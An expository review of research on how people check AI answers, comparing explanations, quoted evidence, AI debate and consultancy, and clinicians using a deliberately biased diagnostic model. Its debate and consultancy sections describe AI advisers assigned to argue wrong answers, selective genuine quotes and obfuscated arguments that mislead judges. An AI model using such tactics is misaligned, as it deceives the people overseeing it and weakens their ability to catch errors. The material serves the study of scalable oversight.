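The experiment probably exaggerates the harm because it misled participants about where the explanations came from. The instructions said that "A different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it was correct, but the same model had written both the answers and the explanations, and its prompt asked it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". People who thought they were reading an independent check had good reason to rely on it, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the explanations and the misleading label. The model also sometimes ignored its prompt and explained why a wrong answer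 was wrong. The researchers kept those texts, which had a smaller effect in the other direction.

The results, including those for the article and the paragraphs, are also limited to people who looked at the evidence, because the researchers dropped responses from anyone who had not opened the supporting material.

### Help with sentences the AI is unsure about

Si and colleagues compared explanations with passages on claims of every kind, but an organisation that can measure its AI's confidence might want people to check only the doubtful cases, where the AI's reasoning is more often wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant, were accurate, and could search the web themselves.

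The researchers trained a fact-checking model to split each sentence into claims, search the web, pick out relevant quotes, explain whether the quotes supported each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict. The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. People without help did better on those 280 sentences.

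Ten groups of about 72 people rated doubtful sentences with different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the results for the 280 sentences. For quotes with reasoning and verdicts, the accuracy when the AI was wrong is calculated from the other two figures.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
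| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Quotes were the only form of help that made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference, though people spent longer on them than on any other form of help. Quotes seem to have helped because the AI picked out the few sentences that mattered. People were also less accurate when the AI was wrong if they saw its verdict with a confidence score, even without its reasoning. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

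Quotes can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may find the right sentence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only that sentence can still reach the correct conclusion. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the results by whether the final verdict was right and did not check the quotes separately.

Whether quotes are the best help depends on how often the AI is right. Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the quotes raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, adding them helps overall if the AI is right more than 74% of the time. The fact-checker was right much less often than that on the doubtful sentences. On sentences where it was more confident, some other kinds of help worked better than quotes.

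The gain from quotes is also less certain than the table suggests. It was the only one of nine comparisons of overall accuracy with unaided raters to reach significance (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine could easily be luck. A larger repeat with quotes reached 75.1% accuracy, but it had no unaided group at the same time. The researchers also offered two more groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. The group with quotes got 72.4% right and the unaided group got 68.9%, a difference that could be chance.

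In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotes no longer improved it significantly, and the full output with a confidence score now lowered it to 70.0%. Practice may have taught people to find evidence for themselves, or the weaker raters may have dropped out. Either way, help that suits beginners may be useless to more skilled checkers, and showing skilled checkers a verdict can make them less accurate.

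Every form of help also made people take longer over each sentence. The paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues saved time because the alternative was reading a whole article. Here the alternative was a web search that people could cut short or skip.

### Evidence next to the verdict

A chat assistant usually gives a verdict, reasons and sources together. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people looked at eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another of why the AI was more or less certain. A comparison group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

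People said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and the explanations in 51.8%, the second most. The table shows how often people chose to use the AI's verdict, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
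| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The three groups did not differ significantly, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. This seems to conflict with other experiments, including the one by Kim and colleagues, in which an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers even when the answers came with links.

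The study's design could account for much of the difference. Every group could see the documents, which may have been enough to judge the claim. The explanations also pointed to specific passages, so readers could compare each explanation with its source. People could express doubt easily too, because they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Choosing more research didn't require them to do any, or to decide that the AI was wrong. The researchers had first asked people to choose between true and false, but changed this because people in a small pilot read the evidence and mostly ignored the AI.

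The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Each group judged about 280 wrong verdicts, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least four percentage points. The 4-point increase with explanations of the verdict could be due to chance, but it is close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found for answers without links.

Even with the evidence in front of them, people relied on how certain the AI was. They used its verdict 62.6% of the time when it was more than 50% certain and 46.5% when it was less certain, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Explanations also made people less likely to open the documents. In the comparison group, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People who trusted the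 AI more also used the documents less.

### Genuine quotes that mislead

Models sometimes invent quotations and references, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on them without looking them up. Software can prevent invented quotations. DeepMind's GopherCite answered questions from pages it found with Google Search and supported each answer with a quote. When the model began a quote, the software let it continue only with text that appeared word for word in the source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports that without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after a short period of training.

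The researchers then paid people to judge whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. These raters did look at the quotes. They accepted a correct answer only 3.5% of the time when it came with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia page, compared with 83.5% when it came with a paragraph that a person had chosen as evidence. They accepted 80% of the answers that GopherCite's best version gave to a set of factual questions.

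On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative. Asked what Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. These answers were false even though the quotes were genuine and relevant. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed this but thought the answers met the definition of "supported". The task also made true answers hard to give, because few pages contain a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

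A selective quote is harder to notice. GopherCite wrote its answer first and then chose a quote to go with it:

P(answer, quote) = P(answer) × P(quote | answer)

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the pages found. Even a perfectly accurate quote can then work like a one-sided explanation, since the system looked for something that fits. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it.

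How a quote was chosen affects how much it should persuade a reader. Suppose 20 studies have tested a treatment, and each has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the treatment works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A reader thinks the treatment has a 50% chance of working and then reads a quote from a study that found a benefit. If the study was picked at random, this result is 16 times as likely when the treatment works, so the reader should become 94% sure that it does. But suppose the system searched all 20 studies for one that found a benefit. It would succeed almost every time if the treatment works, and 64% of the time if it doesn't (1 − 0.95²⁰). The result is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the treatment works, so the reader should be about 61% sure. The quote is the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell from its text how strong the evidence is.

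Evidence without a verdict can still mislead readers if the system chooses quotes to support its own hidden answer. The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' experiment was trained to search for evidence both for and against a claim, which should make its quotes less selective. An opposing AI could also look for the failed replications, as Menick and colleagues suggest.

When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their documents, participants complained that they could not fully trust the evidence, and some treated statistics as a sign that a source was reputable. A precise number copied from an unreliable page could therefore be especially persuasive.

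### What a passage leaves out

A short passage can be accurate and still leave out something that would settle the question. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the sentences needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. For the other claims, GPT-3.5's explanations were less often right (67.6% compared with 80.4%), and people's judgements were worse with every kind of help. The person and the AI are missing the same information, so an explanation written from those passages is a poor way to detect the gap.

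Some claims have no passage that could settle them. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times. A participant who had found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs still judged it true. GPT-3.5 had listed nine tours and labeled the claim as not supported by the evidence. To refute a count, the reader needs a complete list, which a search may not find. Menick and colleagues make the same point about the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which no single short quote could support.

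Answers that combine facts from different parts of a document cause similar problems. Irons and colleagues found that the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy on simple entries, such as a location. On entries that needed a list or a summary, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation. People with paragraphs were also less accurate than people with the article, though that difference could be due to chance. They accepted fewer entries as well, and may have rejected summaries that they could only partly confirm. The researchers had not planned to analyze the two types of entry separately.

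For such answers, a checker might need access to the rest of the document as well as the retrieved passages. Reading further uses up some of the time that retrieval saves, but it gives the checker a chance to find the sentence that the search missed.

### Links that people don't open

In ordinary use, the biggest obstacle to checking a source may be the effort of opening it. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies clicked on links 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time for health questions. In their own experiment, where the task was explicitly to check a claim and the documents were one click away in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any.

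Most evidence-only experiments therefore show what evidence can do for people who read it. A chat assistant that puts a small link after each paragraph makes the same evidence available, but users probably check it much less. Even so, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, although most people never clicked one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sources may have mattered more than their contents. If so, a link to a respected source could also make people trust an answer that the source contradicts. A quote shown next to the answer at least lets readers notice the contradiction without leaving the page.

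## Arguments for and against, and debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs (or two people) argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, and a judge then picks an answer, as any other checker would. An opponent who has read the same source can point out a passage that a debater's quote leaves out. Si et al. and Palod et al. tested explanations that presented both cases, but neither side could reply to the other.

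### Why an opponent might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know much more than they do. Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, when the true total is £49,000. A judge working alone would have to add them all up. With an opponent present, the judge can ask the first AI for separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. To match its claim, these must add up to £50,000, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent says which. The first AI then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After ten splits the dispute is about a single receipt, which the judge checks. Without the opponent, the judge wouldn't know which half to ask about and would probably end up checking a receipt that the AI had reported correctly.

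Irving and colleagues give a general version of this argument. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with modest memory, though perhaps only after an enormous amount of time. They acknowledge that the theory leaves out many important considerations. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and they say it would take significant research to know whether debate works with human judges.

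Debate between two AIs depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). If a false case is harder than a true one to defend against a capable opponent, the best way to win is to tell the truth. If it isn't, the judge sees two equally good cases and learns nothing from the debate.

In the receipts example, the opponent has to know the correct totals to say which half is wrong, so the honest side has to do a lot of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework let the honest debater use exponentially many steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. A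 dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that the opponent can't find the error, despite knowing there must be one. Beth Barnes called these obfuscated arguments in 2020. Debate also depends on people recognising a good refutation when they read one, which no theorem guarantees.

### How a debate experiment works

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The judge never saw the story. Two debaters had read it, and software randomly assigned each debater one of two answers, only one of which was right. Because the stories were fiction, the judge couldn't draw on general knowledge. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

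The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then take turns. Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story. The software highlights quotes that match the story word for word, so the judge knows they are genuine. A debater can still quote selectively or misrepresent what a passage means, but the opponent can respond by quoting the surrounding text.

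After each round, the judge can ask questions, gives a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue. The judge's score is

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who continues twice and ends 80% sure of the right answer scores −0.42. One who ends 95% sure of the wrong answer after the same number of rounds scores −4.42, so a judge who overstates their confidence risks a much lower score. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1.

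The researchers also ran sessions with only one expert, called consultancy, to see what the opponent adds. The software assigns the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, and the judge questions them and decides whether to believe them. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so judges see as much text per round as in a debate.

### The first human judges

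The earliest tests on these questions found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. People who had not read the full text did no better with the two arguments than without them. One objection was that neither side could reply, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People still performed about the same with or without the arguments.

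Michael and colleagues got a different result with longer exchanges and better debaters. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds (2.7 compared with 4.0) and showed the judge less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

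The result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the two kinds of session involved somewhat different people at different times. They also ran several sessions on some questions, but their test treats every session as independent. They ran further checks for both problems.

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in nine the judge missed a clear argument. In six of those debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. The lack of replies might help explain why the one-turn arguments in the earlier study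 did so little.

A judge who always answered 50% would score −1. Judges in debates did slightly better, averaging −0.89, while judges in consultancies did worse, averaging −1.24. Judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time, but their average was low because the ones who were wrong were often very sure.

Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, and the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much as people did, repeated itself more (35% of the quoted text in its debates was repeated, compared with 3% in human ones), and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right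 one. Judges who caught it in a clumsy lie knew which side it was on, but those who caught nothing could still suspect it of lying. An opponent adds little when judges can already tell that a consultant is lying.

### More persuasive debaters

Debate regained its advantage when the AI debaters were stronger. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories and questions from the same collection. The debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and transcripts of at most 900 words. People made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, compared with 40% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

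Judges who could interrupt a debate to ask questions were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript, even though questions could have steered the debaters towards whatever the judge was unsure of.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts for all 161 wrong judgements. The table shows the most common causes, and a judgement can have more than one.

| Cause of a wrong judgement | Consultancies | Debates |
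|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the wrong consultant | 74% | – |
| Debater or consultant on the right side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Debater on the right side did not answer the opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotes could hardly demonstrate the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the text or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge believed the wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |

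In a consultancy, a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether an honest consultant has none to show or a dishonest one is hiding it. When contrary evidence is missing from a debate, it's usually because the honest side overlooked it, which better debaters should do less often.

Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy by comparing debaters of different strength, mostly with AI judges because the comparison needed so many debates. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who argue for an answer without an opponent, became more persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one, presumably because the story contains better quotes supporting the right answer. Among consultants, it helped those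 arguing for the wrong answer more. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful start out bad at arguing for wrong answers and so have more room to improve.

A smaller test with people gave a similar result. Judges were less accurate when weaker models (Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5) debated, although the questions were different. This fits the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these models and stories. The results don't rule out an undiscovered winning strategy for the dishonest side, a possibility that Michael and colleagues raise about their own debaters.

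The judges' confidence helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. Setting aside verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% sure left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Accuracy on the rest must have been about 77%. An organisation could send the less confident cases to someone with time to read the source. Adding up the confidence of several judges on the same question also raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

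### Judges who start with an opinion

People often have stronger feelings about vaccines or climate than about an obscure science-fiction story, so when they check claims on those subjects they may favour the debater on their side. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after a three-round session with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The table shows how often they were right in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

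| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's headline figure is a 15.2-point improvement for people with mainstream views, which is the gap between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (about 56%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and the rest of the gap comes from consultancy lowering it. Sceptical judges gained about as much from debate (7.0 points), but for them the gap between the two setups was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

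The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general views on COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, which might sound wrong to someone who strongly supports masks. The study is therefore good evidence that debate helps on contested subjects and weaker evidence that it overcomes bias.

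Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made sure that many judges began with the wrong belief. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. Each judge first chose between two general statements about, for example, whether anyone has ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of judges who chose the true and the false statement about equal. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

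One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The honest debater cited Concorde and the ban on flights over the United States. The other argued that supersonic passenger flight didn't exist, so no country could ban it. Readers who have heard of Concorde will find the second argument absurd, but others see only two confident assertions and no source.

The experiments included 507 people, but the main result comes from the 92 who read a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their confidence still rose from 57%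 to 73%, a larger increase than among people who read a debate.

This group started at 41.3%, while the others started at around 50%, so part of its 16-point gain may come from a start that was low by chance. Its final 57.6% is also only about one and a half standard errors above a coin flip. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. When their answers are included, calculated from the percentages in the paper, the combined 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller, about 10 points, but it is much firmer evidence that debate helps, because the final figure is three standard errors above chance.

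In the pooled data, debate corrected 35% of the judges who began wrong and misled 16% of those who began right. At these rates, debate raises overall accuracy if fewer than about 69% of judges begin with the right answer and lowers it if more do. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics and balanced the groups, which put their judges in the range where debate raises accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people think about related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The result was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because these people were about as accurate as those who answered the debated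 question. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so there may be no transfer at all. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialists checked them.

The same debates affected AI judges differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so experiments with AI judges are a poor guide to how debate affects people who don't.

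### A lone adviser who is wrong half the time

With capable debaters, the gap between debate and consultancy is remarkably steady.

| Experiment with human judges | Consultancy | Debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% | 10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% | 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10 |
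| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 57.6% | 9 |

In all these experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. No company would sell an assistant that is wrong half the time on two-answer questions. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of the dishonesty that training on human ratings may produce. The even split also keeps the comparison with debate fair, because the judge can't score well in either setup just by trusting the AI.

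These are good reasons for the design, but the ten-point gap then applies only to advisers as unreliable as these. Estimating the gap for an ordinary assistant requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which Rahman and colleagues report. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. After a debate, they agreed with the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time. Discrimination (d′) is 1.05 for debate and 0.67 for consultancy, so the opponent helped judges tell right from wrong, but consultancy also made them much readier to accept an answer. By the break-even formula, judges who hear only one adviser are more accurate than judges of a debate if that adviser is right more than 70% of the time. The same calculation for the human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues gives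 roughly 87%.

The results change again when some mistakes are worse than others. The table applies the rates from Rahman and colleagues to 100 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Rejecting a right answer has a weight of 1, and accepting a wrong one has a weight of either 1 or 10.

| Calculated cost of mistakes on 100 answers | Wrong acceptance costs 1 | Wrong acceptance costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
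| Accept every answer unread | 10 | 100 |
| Consultancy | 21 | 77 |
| Debate | 30 | 57 |

If accepting a wrong answer is only as bad as rejecting a right one, an assistant this accurate needs neither a debate nor a checker. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, debate is the best of the three options, and it beats consultancy until the AI is right about 96% of the time. Like the earlier break-even calculations, this one assumes that judges would behave the same way with a more reliable AI.

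In 2024, Fabien Roger suggested a more realistic comparison, which he called open consultancy. The AI chooses which answer to argue for, as an assistant does, so the judge hears from a mostly honest adviser that is occasionally wrong, either by mistake or on purpose. None of the experiments with human judges described here used it.

Debate also differs from consultancy in two ways, because the judge hears both cases and each side can rebut the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested these differences separately with an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after a single consultancy, 62.0% after reading two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and 65.7% after a debate. On easier questions, two consultancies did about as well as a debate (82.2% compared with 82.5%).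 More than half of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both cases, and the rebuttals mattered mainly on hard questions. For human judges, the evidence on two-sided text without rebuttals is mixed. It did not help in the first study by Parrish and colleagues, and it worked slightly worse than plain Wikipedia paragraphs in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

### Reading the debate or reading the source

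The judges in the story experiments were not allowed to read the story, but a person checking an AI's answer about a contract or a medical study can usually open the document. In those cases, the relevant comparison is with a person who reads it.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that debate can save reading time on a long document with little loss of accuracy. Judges of debates got 88% of questions right, compared with 60% for people without any help. In an earlier study, people with the full text and unlimited time got 89% of such questions right. That figure is probably a little low for the questions Khan and colleagues used, because they kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. A story of roughly 5,000 words takes more than 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and a 900-word debate transcript takes about four.

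A checker in a hurry could, for example, search the document for a name or read only the passages the two sides quoted, but no human judges in these experiments had those options. Khan and colleagues did test an AI judge with only the debaters' quotes, and it was more accurate than with quotes and arguments together. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater who doesn't have to quote the source can invent a story that supports the wrong answer. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who gave feedback said they relied mostly on the quotes. Jain and colleagues similarly found that raters judging doubtful sentences did better with quotes alone than with quotes, reasoning and a verdict. The most useful part of a debate may be that two opponents have searched the source for the passages that matter.

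Quotes from both sides can still leave the judge unable to tell who is right. In the earlier example of 20 studies of a treatment, a system that searched for one favourable result left the reader 61% sure that the treatment works. Suppose an opponent quotes one study that found no benefit. At least one such study will almost certainly exist whether the treatment works or not, so the reader should still be about 61% sure. The opponent only helps by quoting something that covers all the studies, such as a review reporting that 19 of the 20 found no benefit. In the story experiments, one sentence could often refute a false claim, which made the opponent's job easier than it would be in much of medicine or economics.

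Neither of the studies on real-world claims compared debate with evidence alone. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources but did not test whether judges would do as well with the sources alone. Their sessions took about 11 minutes each and raised accuracy by seven points, while Wikipedia paragraphs added 14 points in two and a half minutes in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The claims and participants were different, so this doesn't prove that passages work better, but it does provide a baseline for judging debate. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, although outside the experiment most people could settle whether Concorde existed with one search.

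The case for debate is strongest when people can't get the answer by reading the source, because it is too long or technical or because no single document contains the answer, but there is less evidence for debate in these cases. Carro and colleagues summarise earlier work in which AI judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

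Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulations in mathematics. They note that a stronger model may also know things it can't easily cite. The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to testing that situation with people, since its debaters had no shared text to quote. Its judges were right less than 60% of the time after the debates.

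## Expert checkers, and whether a person adds anything

Most of the checkers and judges in the experiments so far were members of the public, working on stories, trivia or exam questions. A hospital or a bank would ask a professional to check its AI. Professionals know more, so they might notice a bad explanation that fools a lay person. But an AI can be more accurate than the professional, and then the check may not improve the result.

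### Clinicians and a deliberately biased AI

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make its logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether such a review catches errors. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

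Each clinician assessed nine patients. They assessed two without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six came with an AI's rating for each disease, three from a model trained to be reasonably accurate and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap over the X-ray showing the areas the model had used most.

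One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely for anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps, which highlights bone instead of the lungs. Low bone density is a sign of age. Fok and Weld thought an explanation would occasionally reveal a blunder like this one, which the researchers had built into the model.

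| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound AI | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound AI with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased AI, and this difference could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage. They gave little protection, but there is no sign that they led clinicians to follow bad advice more often, as fluent text does with lay checkers.

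The harm from bad advice was about four times the benefit from good advice. An AI that behaved like the sound model for some patients and like the biased one for others would therefore raise accuracy only if it was sound for more than 80% of them. With heatmaps the threshold is 67%, though this figure is uncertain because the heatmaps' effect is uncertain.

Jabbour attributes the failure to the fact that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap shows which area of the image influenced the model, but not what the model inferred from it. Someone who sees a bright patch over the spine has to guess that the model is estimating age, realise that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and then make the diagnosis unaided. A written explanation might do better, since "the patient is over 80" is easy to recognise as a weak reason. It might also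 do worse, because a language model could give a plausible clinical reason that hides the bias. The trial doesn't show which is the case, and its participants were reading cases in a survey, not seeing patients.

Specialists reading scans from their own field got a similar result. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added, but the second gain was not significant.

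### How much the checker knows

Someone who knows the subject can compare an explanation with what they believe. They also have less to gain from it, because they already get many cases right. In the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, the people who knew the answer at once did best with no explanation.

In *Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (2025), four doctors predicted how 106 patients with inflammation of the central nervous system would fare, then predicted again with an AI's help. The AI alone was right for 88.7% of the patients.

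| Doctor | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| Paediatrician | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Junior neurologist | 73.6% | 83.0% |
| Senior neurologist | 83.0% | 86.8% |

The senior neurologist gained least, and none of the doctors ended up doing better than the AI. But the study had only one doctor of each kind, no control group that looked at the cases twice without advice, and no comparison between advice with and without an explanation. The paper's precision and recall figures also imply that 83 of the 106 patients had the more common outcome, so always predicting that outcome would have been right 78% of the time, more often than three of the four doctors on their own. The study is therefore weak evidence about expertise and no evidence that explanations help non-specialists.

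Reviews of many experiments disagree about who benefits most. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that the type of participant made no significant difference. Their later review of generative AI found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants. If novices always gained most, one would expect the opposite, but crowdworkers also differ from professionals in pay, motivation and the tasks researchers give them.

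### Complementary performance

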